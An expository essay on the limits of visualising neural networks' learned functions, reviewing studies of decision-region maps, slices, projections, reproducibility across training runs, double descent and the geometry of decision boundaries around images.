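# Whether pictures of a neural network's learned function reveal its properties

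## A learned function and the ways of picturing it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, which training sets from examples. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Its learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs after training. Researchers often judge this function from pictures, such as maps of a classifier's answers, curves of a prediction against one variable, synthetic images that strongly activate one part of the network, and scatter plots of its internal values. They conclude from these pictures that the function is smooth, for example, or that small changes to the input have little effect on its output. How well these conclusions hold depends on how much of the function the picture shows, which for most networks is very little.

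The learned function f takes d input numbers and returns k output numbers. A network that predicts a house price from thirteen facts about the house and its neighbourhood has d = 13 and k = 1. A classifier of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs takes three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so d = 3,072, and k is the number of labels. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) gives about 150,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs for the 2012 ImageNet contest. The input space is the set of all possible inputs and has d dimensions.

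A neural network passes its input through layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the vector x that reaches it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry, which gives σ(Wx + b). The entries are the layer's units, and the number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. The most common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training adjusts W and b in small steps to lower a loss, a measure of the gap between the network's outputs and the correct answers on a set of training examples. Modern networks have so many units that training can nearly close this gap. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the difference between designs lies in how they behave away from the training examples, and this behavior is mostly what people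 hope a picture will show.

A classifier gives each input the label with the largest output. This rule divides the input space into decision regions, and all inputs in a region get the same label. The surfaces between regions are called decision boundaries. On the boundary between labels i and j, the two outputs are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) remark in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that one can describe a classifier entirely through these boundaries. This is true of its labels but not of the outputs that determine them.

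### Two inputs

If d = 2, every input is a point in the plane, and a computer can evaluate f on a grid of points and colour each by its output. TensorFlow Playground, the teaching tool that Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) describe in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, runs a small network in a web browser and draws its output this way, as a heatmap over a square. It also draws a heatmap of each hidden unit over the same square, so a student can see how the straight edges of the first layer combine into more complicated regions in later layers.

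In *GINN*, Darlow and Storkey (2018) trained a network to reproduce a picture of a bottle. The network took a pixel's horizontal and vertical position as its two inputs, passed them through three layers of sixteen units, and predicted whether the pixel was black or white. Running the network on every pixel position produces a second picture, which a reader can compare with the original.

A plot like this shows the whole function over the plotted area, up to the resolution of the grid. It can miss a stripe of the wrong colour that is narrower than the grid spacing. This problem is avoidable for ReLU networks, which divide the input space into flat-sided tiles and compute a linear function plus a constant on each, so the tiles and their functions describe the network's function completely. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and Balakrishnan, 2023) computes the tiles and the decision boundary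 exactly, without sampling, but only within a chosen region.

### Three thousand inputs

A grid with ten values per input has 100 points when d = 2, 1,000 when d = 3, and 10^3072 when d = 3,072. Even with only two values per input, fully dark and fully bright, the last grid would have about 10^925 points, too many to plot. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Intuitions formed on examples with few dimensions also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the example of the bell curve in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Most of its mass lies near the centre in one or two dimensions, but in many dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell at a constant distance from the centre. For 3,072 independent standard normal variables, that distance is about 55 and the shell is a few units thick.

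Most points in an image classifier's input space are images that look like television static, as happens when the 3,072 input numbers are set at random. Realistic photographs lie in or near a small part of the space, called the data manifold. The name suggests a smooth surface with few dimensions, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) finds far fewer dimensions than pixels in several standard image collections. Estimates of the number can vary widely. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators on images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels; seven of the estimates fall between about 8 and 15, and the eighth is 85. The images also may not lie on a single surface. According to *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), image collections fall into disconnected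 pieces that correspond roughly to the class labels and differ in dimension.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the network's answer. Such inputs can lie very close to ordinary photographs, and a picture of the learned function that does not pass through one does not show that it exists.

### Four ways of making a picture

The most literal method is to evaluate f on a slice, a line or plane through the input space. Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, define the simplest kind, which plots f(x_S, x_C = u) against one or two inputs x_S while holding all the others, x_C, at chosen values u. A slice can also run at an angle to the axes. Balestriero and colleagues show such a slice through three training photographs in a 4,096-dimensional space, for a network that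 distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabbies.

Every value on a slice is a true value of f, but the slice shows nothing off it, and an arbitrary choice of u tends to give a slice with no data nearby. Hurley and colleagues counted the observations close to a slice in tables of 2,000 rows and 15 variables. Slices through randomly picked rows had, on average, 16 observations nearby in a table of house sales, 8 in a table of decathlon results, and about 1 in simulated tables with independent variables, which was in effect the row itself.

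Averaging uses many values of u instead of one. For each value of x_S, the analyst runs f once per row of the data, with the other inputs set to that row's values, and plots the mean output. The resulting partial dependence plot averages out differences between rows in how the prediction changes with x_S. If the prediction rises with x_S for half the rows and falls equally for the rest, the curve is flat.

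One can also choose an output, or a unit inside the network, and search for an input that makes it as large as possible. The search may run through existing photographs, or it may start from an arbitrary image and alter the pixels step by step. The picture is the input it finds, which leaves out how f behaves at every other input, including inputs that score nearly as high and look quite different. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example of this from Huszár. For a unit that responds to images of random noise, the search may return a plain grey square, although the images that activate the unit in practice look like static. This happens because, as with the soap bubble, the probability density of noise peaks at the uniform grey in the middle, where almost no noise image lies.

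The search can also add things to the picture that do not come from f. Without constraints, it often produces meaningless fine-grained patterns, as Offert (2017) notes in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, so researchers build in a preference for natural-looking images. Some of what a viewer recognises in the result may come from that preference.

To make a projection, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations of a hidden layer for each one, perhaps several hundred numbers, and maps each of these vectors to a point on a page. *Coloring black boxes* (2018), which recommends scatter plots of the training data as a routine part of a network's output, concedes that a linear projection cannot show every detail. Paiton and colleagues point out that projections in general can put different points on the same spot, that they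 distort distances, and that they can't be reversed to recover the original points. A linear projection at right angles to the page never increases distances, so points that are separated on the page are at least that far apart in the original space, but points that are close on the page may be far apart in the original space.

### Existence claims and universal claims

One verified instance is enough to establish an existence claim, which is that some input has a property. A universal claim is that every input in a stated set has the property, and a single exception refutes it. People tend to draw both kinds of claim from the same plot without noticing that they have moved from one to the other.

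In *Sliceplorer*, Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller (2017) trained several models to predict median house prices in Boston from thirteen inputs, including the crime rate, and drew many one-dimensional slices of each model along the crime axis. For a network with a single hidden layer of 26 units, some of the curves showed the predicted price rising with crime. Each of these curves shows that such a rise exists, and anyone can check it by running the network on two inputs from the curve, which differ only in crime rate. They saw no such problem in a second network, with hidden layers of five and three units, and suggested that it might be the best model to use. However, a finite number of lines through a thirteen-dimensional space can't establish that the second network has no rising curves, since one may lie between them. Torsney-Weir and colleagues caution that any method based on sampling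 needs enough samples.

The existence claim also has a weakness. The tool spreads its slices over the full range of the inputs, whether or not any real neighbourhood has that combination of values. A rising curve therefore refutes the claim that the prediction never rises with crime, but it may not refute the narrower claim that the prediction never does so for actual houses. A universal claim has to state which inputs it covers before anyone can say what counts as an exception.

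Most properties that people hope to see in a picture are universal, meaning that they must hold in every case. For example, a network is robust around a photograph if no change below a certain size alters the label. One adversarial example disproves this, but a plot that contains none doesn't settle whether the network is robust.

### Two functions with the same plot

A small construction shows how open. Let f have one output, and let P be the plane that someone has plotted. Its points are p + su + tv, where p is a fixed input, u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, and s and t are the coordinates on the page. Write D(x) for the distance from an input x to the nearest point of P. By Pythagoras,

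D(x)² = ‖x − p‖² − (u·(x − p))² − (v·(x − p))².

Now choose any constant c other than zero and define

g(x) = f(x) + c·D(x)².

On the plane D is zero, so f and g have the same plot at every resolution. Off the plane D is positive, so g differs from f at every input that the plot leaves out, and the difference can be large. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in an image on the plane by 0.1, up or down at random, moves the image almost straight off the plane and makes D² about 3,072 × 0.01, or 31. The outputs of f and g then differ by about 31 if c = 1 and by about 31,000 if c = 1,000.

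Measuring slopes on the plane does not distinguish f from g either. The gradient of D² is zero there, so wherever f has a slope, g has the same slope, even in the 3,070 directions perpendicular to the plane, and only the curvature differs.

Adding the term to a classifier's "cat" score alone, with c positive, does not change the map of decision regions on P. If no other score in f exceeds the cat score by more than M on any image, then any c above M/δ² makes the classifier label every image at distance δ or more from P as "cat".

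Although g itself is not a neural network, a close variant of it is. For each of the 3,070 perpendicular directions w, a pair of ReLU units can compute |w·(x − p)|, because ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|. The sum of these absolute values is zero on P and positive everywhere else. Adding it to f takes 6,140 extra units in the first layer and connections that carry the sum to the output.

A better objection is that training would hardly ever produce such a function, which is probably right about this one. But then the evidence that f behaves well off the plane comes from a belief about training, not from the plot. Adversarial examples are a reason to be wary of that belief, since ordinary training does produce functions whose output changes a short distance from an ordinary photograph. Drawing conclusions about the whole function from a slice requires a further premise, such as a limit on how fast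 f can change, and that premise needs its own evidence.

### Why look at all

Pictures suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test. Wickham, Cook and Hofmann write in *Visualizing statistical models* that drawing their own fitted models often surprised them. They fitted 600 small networks to a two-input problem in which a bent line separates two classes perfectly. Accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 per cent, with most networks at 92, and only one got every point right. When they drew all 600 boundaries, they saw that many were straight lines, and a straight line gets 92 per cent of these points right. The accuracy figures alone would not have shown that. Plots of a different kind of model revealed problems in the software that fitted it, which the software's author then fixed.

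Darlow and Storkey noticed "copycat" units in their bottle network, where two units in the last hidden layer started out different and finished with nearly the same boundary. They also saw that a better run had learned the bottle's left-right symmetry and a worse one had not. These are anecdotes from four training runs of one tiny network, but they raise questions that someone could answer by counting, such as how often two units coincide over a hundred runs.

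Leavitt and Morcos argue against relying on intuition and want pictures used as a source of hypotheses that a later test could refute. They worry that a striking picture makes people feel they understand the network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. An easy first check is a null comparison, the same picture made from a case known to lack the property, such as a network with random weights. If copycat units are just as common in the random network, training did not create them.

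## Decision regions drawn on a plane through three images

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues drew classifiers' decision regions on a plane chosen to pass through three photographs. They wanted to know whether a network trained twice ends up with the same decision regions, and whether networks of different designs end up with different ones. They also backed up most of their visual impressions with counts, so readers can check them.

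### How the map is made

Three images that do not lie on one line determine a plane. Call them x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a list of 3,072 numbers, and let v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁. Removing from v₂ the part that runs along v₁ leaves a vector w at right angles to v₁. The points of the plane are then

x₁ + αv₁ + βw,

with α and β as the horizontal and vertical coordinates on the page. Somepalli and colleagues let both run from −0.1 to 1.1, and they stretch the horizontal axis if the third image lies further along it than the second. A computer builds the image that belongs to each grid point, runs the network on it and colours the point by the resulting label, in a stronger shade where the network is more confident.

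Every image on the plane is a blend of the three photographs, whose weights add up to one. Inside the triangle between them, the weights are all positive and the blend looks like a triple exposure. Outside it, at least one weight is negative, so the blend subtracts part of one photograph from the others. At least 65 per cent of the map lies outside the triangle, although Somepalli and colleagues chose this plane because it concentrates on the space between data points. In units of α and β, the plotted square has an area of 1.44 and the triangle has an area of 0.5, or less if the axis is stretched.

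### What the maps showed

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes such as frog, ship and automobile. For their main comparison, Somepalli and colleagues picked three training images at random and drew the decision regions of seven network architectures on the plane through those images. They trained each architecture three times, using a different random seed to set the starting weights each time.

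Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, all gave similar maps. The maps from ViT (the vision transformer) and MLP-Mixer, two newer designs that cut the image into patches, consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional maps lacked. Fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer, gave more complicated and fragmented maps. Retraining a design from a new random seed changed its map only a little, and least of all for WideResNet, a convolutional design with many filters per layer. Somepalli and colleagues therefore suspected that wider networks are more reproducible.

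All of these observations concern a single plane, and a claim about convolutional networks in general needs many more.

### Counting agreement

The reproducibility score is the share of grid points at which two networks give the same label, averaged over many planes. If S is the set of grid points on the plane through a triplet of images, then for networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂

R(θ₁, θ₂) = average over triplets of |{x in S : label(x, θ₁) = label(x, θ₂)}| / |S|.

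Somepalli and colleagues averaged over 500 random image triplets with 2,500 points per triplet, which takes 1.25 million evaluations of a network. They call the result "intersection over union", but their formula gives the fraction of points on which two maps agree. Two maps that agree on 84 per cent of their points have an intersection over union of 72 per cent.

The table gives their scores for three training procedures. SGD and Adam are common rules for adjusting the weights, and SAM is added to such a rule to favour weights around which the loss stays low.

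| Network | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| ViT | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |

The agreement scores support the main impressions from the pictures. Two ResNet-18 networks agree more than two ViTs do, and different convolutional designs also agree closely. The widest network, a WideResNet, reached 86.61 per cent agreement when trained with SGD. Somepalli and colleagues also conclude that SGD gives more reproducible regions than Adam, but it does so in only two of the table's four rows.

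Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Neighbouring points on a plane mostly agree or disagree together, so the effective sample size is closer to 500, the number of planes, than to 1.25 million, the total number of points. If agreement varies from plane to plane with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 500 planes has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 8.6-point gap between ResNet-18 and ViT is far larger than this error, but the 0.27-point gap between VGG's first two scores is smaller.

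Distillation should raise the score, because it trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher" network instead of on the labels alone. In almost every pairing that Somepalli and colleagues tried, the student's regions did match the teacher's better than did those of an ordinary network with the student's design and starting weights. The score can also detect differences that are hard to see. They judged the maps for ResNet-18 with and without mixup, a training method that uses blends of two images, to be almost the same, but the agreement was 77.4 per cent, lower than for two ordinary runs.

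The planes may not have been needed. In the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, the same group measured agreement on ordinary, unblended test images. Two WideResNets agreed on 96.24 per cent of them, two ResNet-18s on 95.96, two ViTs on 86.94 and two MLP-Mixers on 82.55, the same order as on the planes. Agreement between the ResNet-18s falls to 83.74 per cent on the planes and to 84.02 on test photographs altered by random crops, rotations, blurring and colour changes. Retrained networks seem to disagree more on altered images in general, including blends.

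Differences in accuracy also explain some of the contrast between designs. In the table, ViT gets a quarter of test images wrong and ResNet-18 very few, so the two networks can agree on at most about 80 per cent of them. Somepalli and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that the two make similar predictions on test data but draw very different boundaries. The maps would differ even if each network were typical of networks with its accuracy.

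### Fragments near width ten

A second set of maps concerns double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as networks get wider, rises to a peak, then falls again. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths for 4,000 passes through the data. A parameter k, which is 64 in the standard version, sets the number of filters in each layer. In half of the experiment, they gave 20 per cent of the training images random wrong labels, which makes the peak in test error pronounced. Test error peaked at k = 10.

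The next maps show decision regions on planes through three correctly labelled images. With the noisy labels, the network at k = 4 got only one of the three right, and with little confidence. At k = 10 it got all three right, but the map was broken into many small patches of different labels. At k = 20 there were fewer patches, with smoother borders. With clean labels, the maps hardly changed after k = 4.

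To check this on more planes, they counted the connected single-label areas on each plane with an image-processing routine called the watershed method, then averaged the counts over 1,000 triplets to get a fragmentation score. The score peaked sharply near k = 10 with noisy labels. It also peaked near k = 7 with clean labels, which the maps had not made obvious. Reproducibility fell at the same widths, so the patches were in different places after each training run.

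The patches could result from fitting wrong labels, because a network that labels one particular frog a truck needs a small truck region around that frog. Or training at this width could be unstable and create patches that no training example requires. Somepalli and colleagues favour instability, because networks at k = 64 fit nearly all the wrong labels and have far fewer patches. They also measured the distance from each of 5,000 images to the edge of its region in ten random directions. As k rises above 10, this distance grows even for the mislabelled images, while test error falls. The regions around wrong labels therefore get bigger as the network improves, which is evidence against the idea that they cause most of the errors.

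I̶n̶t̶e̶r̶p̶o̶l̶a̶t̶i̶o̶n̶

 means fitting every training example exactly, and Somepalli and colleagues identify k = 10 with the width at which it first becomes possible. Their supplement complicates this. With noisy labels the training error reaches zero only at a much larger k, and at k = 10 the network still fails to fit some of the wrong labels. The peaks in test error and fragmentation do coincide, but the reason for the coincidence is less settled than the name suggests.

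The score counts patches on planes, so it does not give the number of decision regions in the input space. Two patches that are separate on a plane may belong to one region that connects outside it, and the routine misses any patch that falls between grid points. Both problems arise at every width, so the comparison between widths still holds.

### Why planes through scrambled images look uniform

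Somepalli and colleagues also mapped the decision regions on planes through three photographs with shuffled pixels, and on planes through images of uniform random noise. These maps had a few broad areas or a single colour, and the colour depended on the network. DenseNet, a convolutional design, labelled all the noise "bird", while ViT labelled it "frog" or "automobile". The researchers infer that training gives the regions a detailed structure only near the data manifold.

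They attribute the uniformity to concentration of measure, the tendency of a smooth function of many independent variables to stay close to one value. Average brightness is an easy example. In an image of 3,072 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so nearly all such images are equally bright. Their Lemma 2.1 extends this to networks. Let f take n numbers between 0 and 1 and return one number between 0 and 1, and suppose that for all x and y

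|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n)‖x − y‖.

Let m be the median of f over all inputs. For an image x of uniform random pixels, |f(x) − m| ≤ t with probability at least

1 − L·exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

The proof starts from the set of inputs with f ≤ m, which fills at least half of the cube of possible images. By a known geometric inequality, the points within distance ε of such a set fill at least 1 − exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. If ε = t√n/L, the limit on slope guarantees that f exceeds m by at most t at all of these points. The same argument for the inputs with f ≥ m limits how far f can fall below m, and adding the two failure probabilities gives the lemma.

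For L = 1, n = 3,072 and t = 0.05, the failure probability is about 10⁻²², so the bound is nearly 1. But L = 1 is a severe restriction, because it makes the network no steeper than average brightness, which goes from 0 to 1 only between a completely black image and a completely white one. If an output changes by 0.5 over a distance of 0.25, then L/√n is at least 2 and L is at least 111. For L = 111, the lemma's lower bound on the probability is −11.7, which is uninformative because every probability is at least 0. With t = 0.05, the bound becomes uninformative once L passes about 12.

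Slopes this steep are realistic. A confident classifier gives its chosen label a score near 1 at a photograph, and that score must fall to 0.5 or less at the decision boundary, where two labels tie. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries lie close to the CIFAR-10 test images they examined. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) found a boundary point only 0.178 from one image. Another of their images was 2.14 from the nearest boundary point they could find, which would permit a much gentler slope. But the lemma needs one L for the whole cube, so the steepest place determines L.

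So the lemma does not explain the uniform maps observed in ordinary networks. A weaker premise, that the network's slope is small on average over uniform noise, might explain them. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance of f over uniform noise is at most the mean squared length of its gradient over that noise, divided by π². This premise allows a network to be very steep near photographs, and a researcher can measure the average slope directly.

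The lemma matches the pictures only loosely in other ways too. A shuffled photograph keeps the colours of the original, so it is not uniform noise, and a blend of three noise images is greyer than noise. Nearly constant scores also don't guarantee a constant label, because a small change can switch the label when the top two scores are almost equal. This may be why ViT gave noise two different labels.

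### Between the grid points

If two of the photographs are 15 apart, neighbouring points on a 50-by-50 grid are about 0.37 apart, which is twice the distance from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's image to its nearest boundary point. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that matching labels at the points on its own sample grids do not verify the label between them.

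Yousefzadeh and O'Leary dealt with this problem on lines, where a fine grid takes little computation. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers to summarise each image, and plotted its output at the points (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂ between two images. They can calculate a limit K on the slope of the output from the network's weights, and this limit determines how small the step h between points has to be. If the score for "ship" is above 0.5 + Kh/2 at two neighbouring points, it cannot fall to 0.5 between them, because every point in between is within h/2 of one of the two.

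Most of their lines cross the boundary once, far from both images. Five of their six plots show atypical lines, which they say they picked by hand, so the figure alone would mislead readers about how common multiple crossings are. A count over all pairs of correctly classified test ships is more informative, with 89 per cent of the connecting lines staying inside the "ship" region.

SplineCam removes the grid error on a whole plane, for networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise linear parts. Humayun and colleagues start with a polygon on the plane. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into tiles. Within a tile, the first layer computes a linear function plus a constant, so the units in the second layer also switch along straight lines, which cut the tile further. After the last layer, the boundary between two labels is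 a straight segment in every tile it crosses, and the program computes its position up to rounding error.

For a small network that separates two breeds of cat, three planes each took between 5 and 14 minutes to calculate and contained about 60,000 to 120,000 tiles. For the larger VGG networks, Humayun and colleagues replaced max-pooling with averaging for simplicity, so those pictures are exact only for the modified networks. The method does not apply directly to ViT, which contains operations that are not piecewise linear.

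Humayun and colleagues also followed the cat network's boundary during training. In one case it moved out of the plotted area between passes 100 and 150, so the later picture contains no boundary. They point out that every boundary image obtained this way is a combination of the three photographs that define the plane.

They suggest that a single plane might nevertheless be representative. Around each of five training images they drew 20 small squares in random orientations, and the average tile area varied at least ten times less between squares than individual tile areas varied within a square. Averages generally vary less than the values that go into them, so this is weak evidence. It also covers only tile size in squares about 0.07 wide and does not test whether the decision boundary looks the same on different planes. Paiton and colleagues call such planes "hand-picked" and instead choose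 directions in which the boundary is close to the image.

### A curved sheet through the data

Flat planes have another fault, which exact calculation does not touch: most of their points are blends that look like no real photograph. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, replace the plane with a curved sheet fitted to hundreds of images. They first place the images on the page with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. To measure the distance between images x and y, they take evenly spaced points p₀, …, pₙ on the line from x to y and compute

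d(x, y) ≈ Σ [(1 − λ)·J(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖],

where J measures how much the network's label probabilities change from one point to the next, and λ is 0.65. Two images are therefore far apart if the network's answer changes on the way, even if it changes back.

Next they lay a grid over the page and turn each grid point into an image, which is a weighted average of images fitted to the data, with the largest weights on those nearest the point on the page. They run the network on this image and colour the grid point by the predicted label. The background of the scatter plot then shows the predicted labels on a curved surface that follows the data.

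Schulz and colleagues tested both steps on a network with 91.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 300 test images. To test the layout, they predicted the network's label for each image from its five nearest neighbours on the page. The prediction was correct for 96.3 per cent of images, against 18.3 per cent when UMAP used ordinary distance. Much of the improvement follows from the design, since the new distance pushes images with different labels apart. To test the sheet, they checked whether the network gives the reconstructed image the same label as the original. The labels matched for 99.5 per cent of the images used to fit the sheet and 83.3 per cent of the held-out images, so the background has the wrong colour at the positions of about one in six held-out images. If they held out 30 per cent of the 300 images, the 83.3 per cent figure comes from about 90 images and is uncertain by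 about eight points either way.

The method can still reveal real problems. Schulz and colleagues trained a network on clothing images after planting a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the network give a label of the attacker's choice. On the map, some "trousers" lay unexpectedly close to the bags. Images reconstructed from that area showed bags with the pattern in one corner, which the network labelled as trousers with full confidence. This confirms that there are inputs the network mislabels in this way. However, the plotted set included 20 images with the backdoor, and the sheet follows whatever images it is given, so a map of clean images might have missed the problem.

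A curved surface is still two-dimensional. In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) examined methods that turn points on a page back into data, and found that the result is always close to a surface, however many dimensions the data have. *Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* includes DeepView among such methods. Wang and Telea note that even for three-dimensional data, the maps from three methods each showed the classifier's behaviour on only one surface.

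In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) conclude that such a map shows only where the true boundaries intersect the sheet. Their method lets the user pull part of the sheet towards a chosen image with a slider and set how far the pull spreads. The user can then reach more of the input space, one sheet at a time, but has to decide where to pull.

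## The decision boundary around a single image

Planes through three photographs are not enough to tell whether a network is robust around any one of them, because the planes are not chosen to pass near the closest point of the decision boundary. Because the input space has thousands of dimensions, a randomly oriented plane through one photograph almost never shows a nearby boundary, even though it seems a fairer sample of the surroundings.

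### Why a random plane misses the boundary

Suppose that the boundary near a photograph x is flat and lies at distance m, and let n be the vector of length one that points straight at it. Draw a plane through x in a random orientation. The shadow of n on this plane has a length ℓ between 0 and 1, and the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line at distance m/ℓ from x. A disc of radius r around x therefore shows the boundary only if ℓ is at least m/r. In d dimensions the probability of this is

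P = (1 − m²/r²)^((d − 2)/2).

In two dimensions the exponent is zero, so the disc always shows the boundary. In three dimensions, with m = 0.25 and r = 1, 97 per cent of planes show it. A small colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and with the same m and r the probability that a plane shows the boundary is about 10⁻⁴³.

Zooming out reveals the boundary on more planes but exaggerates its distance from the image. A disc of radius 5 shows the boundary on 2 per cent of random planes and a disc of radius 10 on 38 per cent, mostly at more than 20 times its true distance of 0.25. On half of all random planes, the boundary is more than 11.8 from the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 11.8 moves each value by about 0.21, which anyone would notice, while a change of 0.25 moves each by about 0.005.

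*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a more general rule. In a random subspace of q dimensions through the photograph, the nearest point of a flat boundary is usually about m√(d/q) away, because the part of n that lies in the subspace has, on average, q/d of n's squared length. For d = 3,072, the boundary looks about 55 times too far away on a random line and 39 times on a random plane. In a random subspace with one per cent of the dimensions, about 31, the factor falls to 10. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives an upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ on the probability calculated above, consistent with the exact value.

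They tested the rule on four networks, with 1,000 images each. For every image, they divided the boundary distance in a random subspace by the distance in the whole space, then by √(d/q). The result should be 1 if the rule holds. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 for a network that reads handwritten digits. The smallest subspaces still had about 8 dimensions for the digits and 1,500 for ImageNet photographs, so the test did not cover planes.

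The proof covers curved boundaries only if their curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ of the boundary between two labels as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side at its tightest place. The proof requires κm to be at most 0.2·q/d divided by a factor of at least 1. For a plane (q = 2), with m = 0.25 and d = 3,072, R must be at least 1,920, which is 35 times the longest distance between any two images. Hardly any network could meet this condition, so the measurements support the rule better than the theorem does.

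### A thousand lines and the space they span

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured how far they could move from an image before the label changed. For CIFAR-10, they moved along 1,000 random directions at right angles to each other. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they used 784 directions and moved both ways along each.

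If the boundary is flat, the best of 1,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions meets it at about 17 times the shortest distance from the image. The 1,000-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions contains a much closer boundary point, at about √3.07, or 1.75, times the shortest distance. Reaching that point requires combining the directions, so measuring along each one separately misses it. The step size is also too coarse to measure the shortest distance. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues checked the label at intervals that correspond to a distance of 0.43, while an attack that searched for the smallest change needed only 0.18 on average.

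Paiton and colleagues found another fault, which is that the search resets any pixel that leaves the permitted range to the nearest allowed value, and this changes the search's direction. When they repeated the procedure on 100 digit images, no pair of directions stayed exactly perpendicular. The effect is strongest for digit images because most of their pixels are already black or white.

The measurements are more useful for comparing kinds of images. An ordinary photograph and an adversarial example just across the boundary have very different surroundings. From the adversarial example, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original label. With a flat boundary, at most half of all directions would lead back, so the boundary seems to curl around the adversarial example. He et al. caution that their experiments cover only a few attacks.

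### A nearly straight path

A line between two photographs with the same label can also mislead. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew such a line and found that it passed through four other decision regions. A plot of the line suggests that the label's region consists of separate pieces. For three ImageNet networks, a random blend of two images from one region kept their label about 80 per cent of the time, and blends of more images kept it much less often. The regions are therefore not convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region can leave it.

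To find out whether the pieces connect, they wrote a program that looks for a path that stays inside the region. It starts with the straight line. If the line leaves the region, the program takes the midpoint and, where necessary, moves it by the smallest change it can find that restores the label. It repeats this on each half until every sampled point has the right label.

They ran the program on CaffeNet, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three scenarios. Each pair consisted of a photograph and a second image with the same predicted label, which was another photograph, an adversarial example, or random noise altered to receive that label. A path between the two seemed to exist every time. The paths had about ten intermediate anchor points on average and were 0.01% longer than the straight line between their endpoints.

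A path with that ratio can still stray from the straight line by up to 0.7 per cent of the distance between its ends, because, by Pythagoras, the extra length grows with the square of the detour. If two photographs are 150 apart, the path can stray by about 1, which is four times the boundary distance of 0.25 used above. A path can thus be almost as short as the straight line and still avoid obstacles that a plot of the line would show.

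The program checked each path only at intervals of a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images, which does not prove that the whole path stays inside the region. Fawzi and colleagues state in a footnote that the boundary could cross a path between neighbouring points. They consider the sampling conservative, but a proof would need a limit on the network's slope, like the one that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary calculated for their lines. Even proving that every tested path stays inside the region would not prove that the region is connected, because that requires a path between every pair of points in it. If all 1,000 pairs in a scenario succeeded, the failure rate for pairs chosen the same way is probably below 0.3 per cent.

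### Few curved directions

The same study measured how the boundary bends. At a point on the boundary between labels i and j, let F = fᵢ − fⱼ. The gradient ∇F points straight across the boundary. Take a direction v of length one that runs along the boundary, and cut with the plane that contains v and ∇F. The boundary appears on this plane as a curve, whose curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of F, it equals

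κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

The boundary bends more in some directions than in others. The principal directions are d − 1 perpendicular directions along the boundary, including those with the largest and smallest curvatures. Their curvatures κ₁, κ₂, … are the principal curvatures, and they determine the curvature in every other direction. If cᵢ is the component of v along principal direction i, then κ(v) = Σcᵢ²κᵢ.

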